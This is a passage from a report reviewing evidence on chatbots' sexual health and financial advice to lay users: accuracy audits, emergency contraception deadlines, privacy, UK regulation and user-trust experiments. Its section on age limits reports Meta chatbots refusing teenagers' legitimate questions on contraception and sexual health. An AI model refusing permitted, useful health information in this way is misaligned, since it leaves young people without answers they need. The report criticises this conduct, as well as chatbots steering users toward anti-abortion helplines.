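The best recent results are for contraception. In January 2026, Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, along with OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, on ten invented cases (*The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, 2026). Two gynaecologists graded the replies without knowing which system had written them. All 30 replies contained every point the graders considered essential, and none was unsafe. With only ten cases, though, each system's true rate of complete and safe replies could be as low as about 72%.

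The cases also included details that a novice user might leave out. One described a 33-year-old with epilepsy who takes lamotrigine and wants hormonal contraception, followed by the question "How would you consult this patient?" All three systems noted that oestrogen can lower the level of lamotrigine in the blood and bring on seizures. A woman who doesn't know that the two drugs interact might ask which pill is best for her skin and never mention her epilepsy.

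Chatbots' scores on HIV questions depend heavily on where the questions come from. Tarhan and Ozdemir (2025), in *Comparison of the accuracy and reliability of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini*, asked two 2024 models 156 questions. Two infectious disease specialists graded the answers, and a third reviewed the ones they disagreed on.

| Source of the questions | Questions | ChatGPT-4o, completely correct | Gemini 1.5 Flash, completely correct |
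|---|---|---|---|
| US public health agency's answers for the public | 69 | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Social media and web searches | 39 | 94.9% | 87.2% |
| Clinical guidelines | 48 | 47.9% | 35.4% |
| All | 156 | 81.4% | 71.8% |

According to the study's summary, both models did worst on HIV prevention and treatment. Nearly all of that weakness lies in the questions drawn from guidelines. ChatGPT-4o answered all 26 prevention and treatment questions from public sources completely correctly, but only 17 of the 38 from guidelines. A novice can therefore expect much better answers about how to lower the risk of infection than the overall score implies, though not about a particular drug regimen. The researchers also left out questions with grammatical errors, which real users often write.

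Older models made errors about HIV that a novice could hardly have caught. Odefsey is a treatment for people who already have the virus, but *HIV Prevention and Treatment Information from Four Artificial Intelligence Platforms* reports that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, described it as an approved drug for preventing HIV and cited a study in which it was 99% effective.

Chatbots' answers about syphilis were usually correct but incomplete. *Comparative analysis of language models in addressing syphilis-related queries* tested ten models, including ChatGPT 4.0 and Llama 3.0, on ten questions from World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheets. Graders judged 73 of the 100 answers completely correct but only 13 comprehensive. They rated none of the WHO's own answers comprehensive and preferred the chatbot's answer in 62 of 100 comparisons, so a low completeness score doesn't mean that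 users would have learned more from an official page.

Most of these audits used questions that researchers had written or tidied up. The largest collection of novices' own questions comes from Nepal. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), Sharma, Khadka and colleagues ran workshops between October 2023 and February 2024 where people asked GPT-3.5 questions, mostly in Nepali. Experts in sexual and reproductive health graded the replies to 14,132 of these questions. They judged 62.1% of the replies accurate, but only 35.1% "proper", meaning accurate, sufficient, safe, in the right language and free of other faults.

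Part of that shortfall came from a length limit the researchers set to keep replies short, which cut off 65% of them mid-sentence. The paper also states that 74.0% of all replies lacked necessary information, which can't be right if 35.1% had no such gap. Its five figures for usability problems add up to 100%, so the 74.0% is probably a share of the problems found.

Sharma and colleagues repeated 100 of the questions with GPT-4. Accurate replies rose from 26 to 50 and proper ones from 1 to 12, and none were cut off. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate replies, 17 were in Nepali written in the Latin alphabet, the way most participants typed. Newer models have probably improved on this, but scores from tests in English may not carry over to other languages.

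### Emergency contraception, and why "within 72 hours" can mislead

Suppose a woman has unprotected sex and, 82 hours later, asks a chatbot whether she can still take the morning-after pill. It replies that the pill should be taken within 72 hours, so she concludes that she is too late and does nothing.

The reply is true of levonorgestrel, the pill that American pharmacies sell without a prescription, which is licensed in the UK for use up to 72 hours after sex. Another pill, ulipristal, works up to 120 hours after sex, which gives her until 11 pm on Wednesday. A clinic could also fit a copper intrauterine device (IUD), which is more effective than either pill. Because the reply covered only levonorgestrel, she has missed two options that were still available.

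Official guidance gives these limits:

| Method | WHO's *Emergency contraception* (2021) | UK: FSRH's *Emergency Contraception* (2017), amended in 2026 | US: *U.S. Selected Practice Recommendations for Contraceptive Use, 2024* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levonorgestrel pill | Within 120 hours | Licensed to 72 hours; evidence suggests no effect after 96 | Within 5 days |
| Ulipristal pill | Within 120 hours; better than other pills from 72 hours | Effective up to 120 hours | Within 5 days; more effective than levonorgestrel after day 3 |
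| Copper IUD | Within 5 days | Within 5 days of the first unprotected sex in the cycle, or of the earliest likely ovulation, whichever is later | Within 5 days, or later if no more than 5 days after ovulation |

The ovulation rule can extend the deadline for fitting the IUD by several days. If the woman has a regular 28-day cycle and had sex on day 10, her earliest likely ovulation is around day 14. Under the UK rule, a clinic could fit the IUD until day 19, nine days after sex.

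A chatbot that gives the longer limit can mislead her too. If it says that emergency pills work for five days, she might buy levonorgestrel on Wednesday afternoon, about 112 hours after sex. According to the UK guideline's interpretation of the evidence, that pill would do nothing, though the American guidance cites five studies in which levonorgestrel still lowered the risk of pregnancy on the fifth day. Both guidelines rate ulipristal as more effective at that stage, so she would have missed a better option that was still available.

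Checking a reputable website might not help her. MSD Manuals' *Emergency Contraception* page for the public gives three days as the time limit for taking levonorgestrel, but Casey's *Emergency Contraception*, the same publisher's page for professionals, gives 120 hours (five days).

A woman asking about emergency contraception may not know that other facts can change the answer. According to FSRH, emergency contraceptive pills appear not to work after ovulation, a higher body weight may make them less effective (levonorgestrel in particular), and some medicines weaken both levonorgestrel and ulipristal. Restarting her usual pill the next morning could also make ulipristal less effective, because many ordinary contraceptive pills contain a progestogen, a hormone that could reduce ulipristal's effect if taken in the five days after it. FSRH advises clinicians who refer a woman elsewhere for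 an IUD to give her an emergency pill at once, in case the IUD is not fitted.

A safe reply would ask when she had sex and what medicines she takes, name all three methods with their limits, and tell her to contact a pharmacy or clinic that day. The reply that sent her away would pass an audit that checks only whether each statement is true. Psilopatis and colleagues also graded completeness, but none of their ten cases covered which methods still work several days after sex.

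### Abortion

Some of the evidence on abortion is out of date. Salon (2026) cites a 2025 study that found only 65% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers acceptable, but OpenAI replaced that model long ago. More recent work looks at where chatbots send people.

Campaign for Accountability (2025), an American watchdog group, asked ChatGPT, Google, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity about a woman's options after taking mifepristone, the first of the two drugs normally used in a medical abortion. In reply to at least one of two questions, all five directed her to an "abortion pill reversal" helpline run by the anti-abortion organisation Heartbeat International. Two questions per system are too few to establish how often this happens. Salon reports that journalists at openDemocracy found similar nudges towards anti-abortion resources in July 2026.

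Amnesty International UK, which supports abortion rights, says some organisations write web pages in a form that AI search tools readily cite, much as companies have long written pages to rank high on Google. In its example, Google's AI summary for a question about changing one's mind after taking mifepristone cited three pages, two of them from crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from abortion. A well-organised campaign can therefore influence which pages a chatbot's web search finds.

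Chatbots also lead people to abortion services. Women on Web's *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* reports that ChatGPT sent the organisation's main website 431 clicks in 2024 and 8,623 in 2025. Requests for abortion pills from these visitors rose from 38 to 1,167. Ten countries, most of them with highly restrictive laws, accounted for 56.7% of the clicks. These figures don't include people who asked the same questions and ended up elsewhere.

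A medically sound answer can still be useless where the law varies by place. A participant in Kaleva and colleagues' study, who lives in Indiana, said a chatbot had listed clinics in Texas that could not legally perform an abortion.

### Services built for sexual health

In 2019, Planned Parenthood launched Roo, a chatbot for teenagers that matches questions to answers the organization's educators wrote. A chatbot of this kind can't invent a drug approval, but it is no help with questions its prewritten answers don't cover.

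Newer services combine LLMs with a library of checked material. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Chatbot to Enhance HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* describes CHIA, which uses GPT-4o and a validated database on HIV and pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that prevents infection. CHIA's developers also trained it in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. *SARHAchat* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot for contraceptive counselling.

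These services can also prompt users for information they leave out. *Breaking barriers* reviewed 130 conversations from an HIV counselling app for adults in South Africa. The model's questions covered condoms, partners and drug use, which many people would not volunteer.

There is little evidence yet that such services work better than a general chatbot. CHIA's published test was internal, and SARHAchat is a proof of concept. Sayed, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support*, call PrEP chatbots "still nascent" and describe how they plan to evaluate their own. The Nepali project did include a direct comparison, in which some participants used a version of GPT-3.5 that looked up passages in 22 booklets, leaflets and training manuals. This version was about as accurate as the plain model, but the two differed in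 usability and safety.

There is less evidence on adolescents. About 30% of the people recruited in Nepal were aged 11 to 20, but Sharma and colleagues graded the replies and did not study what users understood or did next. The sessions also took place in groups where participants could see each other's screens, so they may have avoided the questions they most wanted to ask. To test whether a service like Roo helps teenagers more than ChatGPT does, researchers would need to run a trial in which they assign teenagers to one or the other and track what they learn and whether they get care in time.

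### Age limits

Companies have good reason to keep sexual content away from children. The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta changed its chatbots in August 2025 to stop them engaging in romantic or sexualised talk with teenagers. The change followed criticism and political pressure over the chatbots' conversations with minors.

Leaked rules suggest that Meta went further. Parmar's *Leaked documents show Meta cracking down on access to abortion information* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that the company's AI would not discuss abortion with teenagers. According to *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* (KFF Health News, 2026), the documents forbid "content that provides advice or opinion about sexual health" for underage users. *Zuck's Chatbot Might Flirt With Minors*, Briefly's summary of the same report, lists puberty, periods, contraception, consent and the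 prevention of STIs and HIV among the examples.

Meta disputes this account. The anti-abortion group Live Action quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the chatbots give teenagers "factual information on sexual health" but not advice.

That line is hard to follow in practice. A 16-year-old in the position of the woman above needs both the fact that ulipristal works for up to 120 hours and the advice to go to a clinic today, and she may have no adult she can safely ask. A parent might reply that a company should not counsel a child about sex without the family's knowledge, and that a chatbot can't tell whether a child is asking because someone is abusing her. But refusing to answer doesn't involve a parent either. At the least, the chatbot could state the facts and the deadline and name a confidential service.

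Filters can also be both too loose and too strict. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that Meta AI engaged with sexual content while refusing to answer teenagers' legitimate questions about growing up. Age checks let underage users through too. Vilcarino reports that 47% of minors, presumably those under 13, use services with a minimum age of 13.

If Meta applies the leaked rules as written, teenagers will lose access to answers that experts rate fairly well. SMSNA's *Study Looks into Which Free AI Chatbots Can Be Trusted* summarises a 2026 comparison in which Meta AI and Perplexity scored highest on sexual health questions. The leaked rules are Meta's instructions to its developers and don't show how often the chatbot refuses. Researchers could measure over-blocking by sending the same plain questions from adult and teenage accounts and counting the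 refusals.

### Who can see the conversation

Doctors have a professional duty to keep what patients tell them confidential. In the United States, a law called HIPAA also restricts what clinics and insurers may disclose, but it generally doesn't cover what someone types into a general-purpose chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot usually stores the conversation and, depending on the settings, may use it to train models. A court can order the company to hand over the conversation, and although courts can also obtain medical records, the law puts more conditions on that. Often a parent or partner is more likely to read the conversation, since they can open the chat history on an unlocked phone.

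Users often misunderstand how their data is protected. Kaleva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which many people who used chatbots for mental health support assumed that HIPAA protected them. In Kaleva and colleagues' own study, some participants thought they could delete their data by closing the browser or asking the chatbot to do it. Few did anything to protect themselves beyond leaving out details or deleting data. Most were comfortable sharing sexual health information in return for a useful answer, but abortion was an exception, especially for people in states that ban it, who feared prosecution.

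Pew Research Center found that Americans who ask chatbots about health are divided over whether they are comfortable sharing personal health information. In the survey of Americans aged 18 to 29, 52% of those who sought an STI diagnosis had uploaded photos, and 44% had disclosed a partner's infection status.

Action Canada (2025), a sexual health charity, advises people not to give a chatbot any personal information, including details about their health. This protects their privacy but makes the answers worse. For example, a chatbot can't determine which emergency contraceptive will still work unless the user says when she had sex and what medicines she takes. She can give those details without her name, her town or anything about her partner, but if she is logged in, the company can still link the conversation to her account.

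## Answers about money

A chatbot's financial advice is harder to grade than its medical advice. Meningitis is an emergency in every country, but tax rates, savings accounts and pension rules differ between countries and often change each year. An answer about UK tax that is correct in March may be wrong in April, when a new tax year begins. The right answer also depends on the person. Putting £5,000 into a share fund may suit someone with a secure job and no debts, but someone paying 25% interest on a credit card would do better to clear the card first. Outcomes are an unreliable way to grade the advice, because a bad choice may take years to show and a reckless one can turn out well by luck.

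Researchers check factual answers about money against the rules in force at the time. When a question has no single right answer, such as how much of someone's savings should be in stocks, they compare the advice with economic theory or check whether it changes for no good reason.

### The Which? tests

In November 2025 Which? published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. Its researchers had asked each of them 40 common questions in September about money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. They used a UK internet address, and a clean browser each time so that earlier searches could not affect the replies. AI Overviews appeared for only 28 questions, which left 228 replies to mark.

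Experts at Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, rated each reply for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility covered whether the reply gave clear warnings, such as advice to see a professional. The researchers then combined the ratings into a score out of 100.

In 2026 Which? ran a test only on money. It put 15 popular questions about pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages to the free versions of five tools. Experts again marked the replies on five criteria, each worth 20 points.

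| Tool | 2025 test, all subjects | 2026 test, money only | 2026 test, accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61% |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67% |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested | Not tested |

A score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were right, because experts also gave marks for partly correct replies and for qualities other than accuracy. The rankings are a poor guide to which tool to use. Perplexity came first in one test and joint last in the other, and a gap of a few points on 15 questions could easily be due to chance. In the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe), the journalist who ran the 2026 test calls it "just a snapshot".

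The tools did best on questions with stable, widely published answers, such as how equity release works, how to pay off debt and how much the state pension is worth. Many of the errors involved facts that change. Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. ChatGPT sent a user looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that stopped applying in October 2024. The tools also tended to answer as if the user were American unless the question mentioned the UK.

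An answer can also cost the user money without being false. When asked about tax refunds in the 2025 test, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees as well as to the government's free service.

### The £25,000 Isa question

One question in the 2025 test contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA (individual savings account) is a UK account in which interest and investment gains are tax-free, and a person could pay in no more than £20,000 that year. Laughlin reported that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000.

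The error passes into the advice because the user asks how to invest the money, not how much the allowance is. A chatbot might suggest putting £15,000 into a stocks and shares Isa and £10,000 into a cash Isa. Each payment would be allowed on its own, but together they exceed the limit, which the reply may not mention. A user who checked the reply sentence by sentence might therefore find nothing false.

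Money paid in above the limit does not qualify for the tax exemption. HMRC, the UK tax authority, can have the provider remove the excess from the Isa, and the saver may owe tax on what it earned. The bill would usually be small. At 4% interest, the extra £5,000 would earn £200 in a year. A higher-rate taxpayer who had already used the tax-free allowance for interest would owe 40% of that, or £80, and most basic-rate taxpayers would owe nothing. A single provider would normally refuse the excess, so the mistake is easiest to make with accounts at two providers.

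A later test suggests that the wrong figure in the question was part of the problem. Jenkin (2026), in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, asked the free version of ChatGPT in March 2026 where to put £25,000. It suggested paying £20,000, the limit, into a cash Isa and the rest into an instant-access account. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT between the two tests, which may also have improved the answer.

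ChatGPT made other mistakes in the same conversation. It said that the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which repays savers if a bank fails, covered up to £85,000. The limit had risen to £120,000 three months earlier. ChatGPT repeated the old figure when Jenkin asked about the limit directly, and corrected it only when he asked for the source.

That error would do little harm, because it could only lead savers to spread their money across more banks than necessary. ChatGPT also quoted a rate of 4.5% for an account that paid 3.75%, a difference of about £38 a year on £5,000. More dangerously, ChatGPT answered as if every provider belonged to the FSCS, and someone who saves with a provider outside the scheme could lose everything.

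### How one answer about risk sets the advice

Before recommending investments, an adviser needs to know how much risk a person is willing to take and how large a loss she could afford. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models rely almost entirely on the user's stated willingness to take risk. They largely ignore age, income, how soon the person will need the money and how much money she can access quickly. A model might therefore advise someone who says she is comfortable with risk to hold mostly stocks, even if she needs the money for a house next year.

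*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) showed that relying heavily on one answer also makes the advice unstable. The researchers used a US survey that had asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take, and 41% of households changed their answer. They described 800 of the households to seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and varied only the risk answer.

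When a household's answer changed between the two surveys, the share of savings the models recommended putting in stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Sending the same description twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people had good reason to change their answer, because the 2008 financial crisis happened between the surveys. But the advice varied about as much when the researchers used a European study that questioned people six months apart, with no crisis in between.

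Bakshi and colleagues tried telling the models that people's answers to the risk question are unreliable. This steadied the advice from most models, but it also overrode the preferences of cautious people. For those who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

A follow-up question worked better. In a scripted exchange, the adviser asked why the client's answer differed from an earlier one. When the client called the difference a slip, the average change in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The advice changed accordingly if the client said the difference was deliberate. Because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, the test measures how well models use a clear answer but not whether they would ask for one.

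Chatbots ask for some personal details. When Which? asked how much a user could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for the user's salary and deposit, while Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only about salary. Which? does not say whether any of them asked about existing debts, which also affect how much a bank will lend. None of these audits measured how often chatbots ask about debts or attitude to risk before recommending an investment.

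### Sex, age and income

The best evidence on whether advice depends on the user's sex comes from requests that ordinary people wrote. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2, the latest ChatGPT model at the time. To test the effect of sex, they randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the requests that did not reveal the writer's sex.

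The recommended share in diversified stock funds was 0.54 percentage points lower when the same request had the female label. What people wrote made a bigger difference. With the same label, requests written by women led to a share 0.96 points lower than requests written by men. Women wrote more about debt and safe places for savings, and men wrote more about stocks. Labels giving the user's race had essentially no effect.

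No user could notice a gap this small, because the recommended stock share typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation) when the researchers sent the same request five times. Small differences can still add up over a lifetime. In a simulation of people who followed the advice every year, women's requests led to an average of $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than men's. Requests from people who got at least one of five basic finance questions wrong led to $46,000 less than requests from people who got all five right.

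*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) contains starker examples from India. In one pair of replies, a man was advised to save at least 10% of his monthly income, while a woman was advised to save a small amount regularly, "even if it is just Rs. 100" (about a dollar). In another pair, the man was advised to keep an emergency fund covering six months of expenses, and the woman one covering at least three. These examples illustrate biased advice but do not establish how common it is.

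Varying the advice by age is easier to defend, because younger people have longer to recover from a fall in the market. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, the models advised people who gave the highest rating for risk tolerance to hold about 85% in stocks if they were under 40 and 55% if they were 60 or over. At the lowest rating, however, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks, regardless of age or wealth.

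Advice to younger people also shifts more when they change their minds about risk. Across all households, including those that gave the same answer twice, the recommended stock share moved by an average of 20.4 points for people under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and their changes had a larger effect on the models' recommendations.

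### Experiments with users

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a chatbot's financial advice is poor. The study recruited 64 people at a university, and 60 gave usable data. Each participant read a short story about an investor and played that investor. An adviser running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies, one at a time.

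Participants then ranked the companies. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In the first experiment, 29 people used both a generic adviser and one that used the preferences it had gathered. The average correlation was 0.11 with the generic adviser and 0.31 with the personalised one. Personalisation helped only when the adviser had recorded more than half of a person's preferences correctly, in which case the correlation was 0.48. Otherwise it was −0.23, meaning that people tended to prefer the less suitable companies. Participants trusted the two advisers about equally.

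Misunderstandings were common. A human expert who interviewed some of the participants identified 85% of the preferences, while the model identified 70%. For an investor who liked undervalued companies and risk, the model identified only 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some participants confused basic terms, such as growth and value stocks, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that contradicted what participants had said.

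In the second experiment, 31 people used two personalised advisers, one extraverted and one conscientious. The correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.12 for the extraverted adviser and 0.26 for the conscientious one. Participants were still more willing to use the extraverted adviser, rating their willingness 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one. The extraverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks.

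The evidence that people trusted the extraverted adviser more is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. Among all participants in the second experiment, ratings of emotional trust were nearly equal, at 5.15 and 5.04. The difference was significant (5.24 against 4.71) only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood, a group of only 17, judging from the averages. Takayanagi and colleagues also report no significance test for the difference in guidance between the two personalities. The "extraverted" adviser was also designed to be more agreeable and less conscientious, so its worse guidance may not be due to extraversion.

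Newer experiments are larger. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance among 11 products. Participants then saw an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random, and could revise their choices. Overall, 81% revised them, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation.

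About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into stocks, the two groups would have ended up about 15 points apart. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect. The two groups' portfolios offered similar expected returns for the risk involved, so the experiment does not show that people were wrong to follow the advice.

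People may not think more highly of an AI that has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people ranked three stocks that were about equally good, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI tailored the content of its advice to the user, people moved closer to its view. They felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

### The case for asking a chatbot

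Comparing a chatbot with a good human adviser is unrealistic for most people. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the FCA, reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice and that savers hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Without a chatbot, someone who cannot afford an adviser may rely on a relative, a social media video or nothing at all. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advice can itself be costly, poor and distorted by conflicts of interest, and that popular finance books often contain fallacies.

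Their simulation is the best evidence that chatbots could help. For each year of a simulated person's adult life, the researchers took a request from a survey participant of similar age, income and employment status, updated the figures in it and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The researchers then applied random changes in income, employment and investment returns before simulating the next year.

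Following the advice would have moved most participants closer to what economists recommend. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real participants, at all ages, had saved little. The model mostly recommended diversified stock funds instead of individual companies or cryptocurrency, with a smaller share in stocks after about age 45. It also raised matters that users had left out, such as keeping money within easy reach, which only 6% of participants mentioned but 84% of the replies did. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

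But the advice led people who lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid this, and led retired people to spend too little. The advice on spending improved when the researchers replaced participants' requests with a structured one that gave full financial details and mentioned planning over a lifetime. Few novices would write such a request. Only 34% of participants gave any dollar amount when they described their finances.

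The benefits also depend on people following the advice every year, which the researchers did not test. Although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the requests, the simulated people could not borrow, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5.2 gives good advice to someone with credit-card debt. Among these studies, only the short test by Which? provides evidence on debt.

People who use a chatbot instead of social media may still get answers that draw on social media. In Which?'s 2026 test, AI Overviews cited a YouTube video promoting shares in an answer about investing, and ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread about council tax. A user who would distrust the video on its own may not notice that the answer relies on it.

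### Information, regulated advice and redress

In the UK, a general explanation of index funds counts as information. Recommending a particular fund because it suits someone's circumstances is regulated advice, and a firm needs the Financial Conduct Authority's permission to give it. An authorised adviser must find out enough about the client to judge whether the recommendation is suitable. If it was unsuitable, the client can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. Neither scheme covers losses caused only by an ordinary fall in the market.

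People who lose money on a general-purpose chatbot's suggestion have no such route. They could sue the company, but would have to fund the case and prove that the company owed them a duty. Many do not know they lack that route. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports on an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Among the younger respondents, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

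The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, whereas tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within it. But general-purpose chatbots do more than explain financial terms. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 named Vanguard investment products in 7% of its replies. *Between the Lines* (2026), a paper on detecting investment advice in multi-turn conversations, includes a category for chats that come close to a personal recommendation without explicitly endorsing a product. Users may find it hard to tell these chats from a personal recommendation.

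Some lawyers think the FCA has set the regulatory boundary in the wrong place. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's view of general-purpose AI deserves serious scrutiny. Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA review the boundary within three to six months. In October the FCA asked AI companies, without setting a deadline, for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", which would tell users that they have no protection but would not protect them.

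The UK has also created a regulated service called "targeted support", which sits between information and full advice. The FCA's *PS25/22* sets out the rules, which cover pensions and investments. PwC explains that firms can make ready-made suggestions to groups of people with similar needs without fully assessing each person. For example, a pension provider could identify customers in their forties who pay in very little and suggest a higher contribution. Firms need permission to offer targeted support. CMS's *Targeted support* notes that the FCA and the Ombudsman have issued a joint statement on how they will handle complaints.

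Targeted support could therefore give people who cannot afford an adviser a free or cheap suggestion with a route to redress. That protection does not cover ordinary chatbots. An authorised firm could deliver targeted support through a chatbot, but the firm would remain responsible for the result. The scheme is also new. Panayi (2026) reports in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* that it took effect on 6 April 2026 and that only 19 firms had been using the FCA's pre-application service in January.

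EU law makes a similar distinction. It defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a financial instrument, and requires firms to check that their advice suits the client. US federal law requires people and companies in the business of advising others about securities for pay to act in the client's best interest. It generally exempts publishers who give every reader the same advice, but this exemption fits poorly with a chatbot that adapts its answer to the user's salary and savings. In either system, a user who wanted to rely on these duties would first have to show that the AI company was acting as an adviser.

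## How people decide whether to believe or check an answer

Someone who loses money by following a general-purpose chatbot's advice is unlikely to be compensated, and a delay in going to hospital can't be undone. Novices therefore need to catch wrong answers before acting on them, either by judging the answer or by checking it elsewhere. Experiments suggest that they judge answers poorly, and that some people check everything while others check nothing.

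### Telling good answers from bad

An inaccurate AI answer to a medical question can look as good to a layperson as a doctor's answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online healthcare platform had written some of the answers. A language model had generated the rest, which physicians sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'.

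Participants were also inclined to act on the inaccurate answers by following potentially harmful advice or seeking medical care they didn't need.

People seem to have noticed some of the difference in quality, since the accurate AI answers did best. But a user at home sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with, so she has no reason to doubt one that seems as sound as a doctor's. The model in the study dates from 2024 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably no easier to spot.

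In a later experiment with 5,151 American AI users, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found almost as small a gap. Before learning which answers were right, people rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63.

People might learn with experience which chatbots to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much people still relied on it.

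When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants did not learn to distrust the assistants that were always wrong. Those assistants persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the assistants that were always right, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds were equally persuasive.

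The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a trial run got 47% right, no better than chance. The assistant did better when arguing for the truth only if the participant had started out very confident, so the truth had no such advantage with people who lacked a firm view. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a similar result. A model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and true arguments had no consistent advantage over false ones.

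Outside the laboratory, feedback on advice is often late, as with investments, or misleading. For example, someone with a cold recovers within days whatever the chatbot advised, but may credit the advice.

### What people say about checking

Most chatbot users say they check the answers. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. They found that 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 14 said always and 39 said never. Those 947 range from people who check once in a while to people who check nearly everything. The survey also asked about seven ways of checking, so the totals depend on how the researchers combined the replies.

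People most often checked a chatbot's answer by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot provided, or seeing what other people had said on the internet. They least often compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was.

Respondents, who could give several reasons, said they checked answers to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%), to be sure before passing them on (52.2%) and to test how accurate the AI was (39.8%). Only 38.9% said they checked because the subject was important or high-stakes. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question, and 72% thought so for financial planning. Perhaps many people would like the chatbot to warn them but don't look for errors themselves. Some may also have used chatbots mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as writing and editing.

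Respondents had reason to be careful, since 81% had noticed at least one false answer in the previous 30 days. Most (95.4%) were also at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy. Shekar and colleagues' results suggest that much of this confidence is misplaced, at least for medical answers.

### What people do when researchers record it

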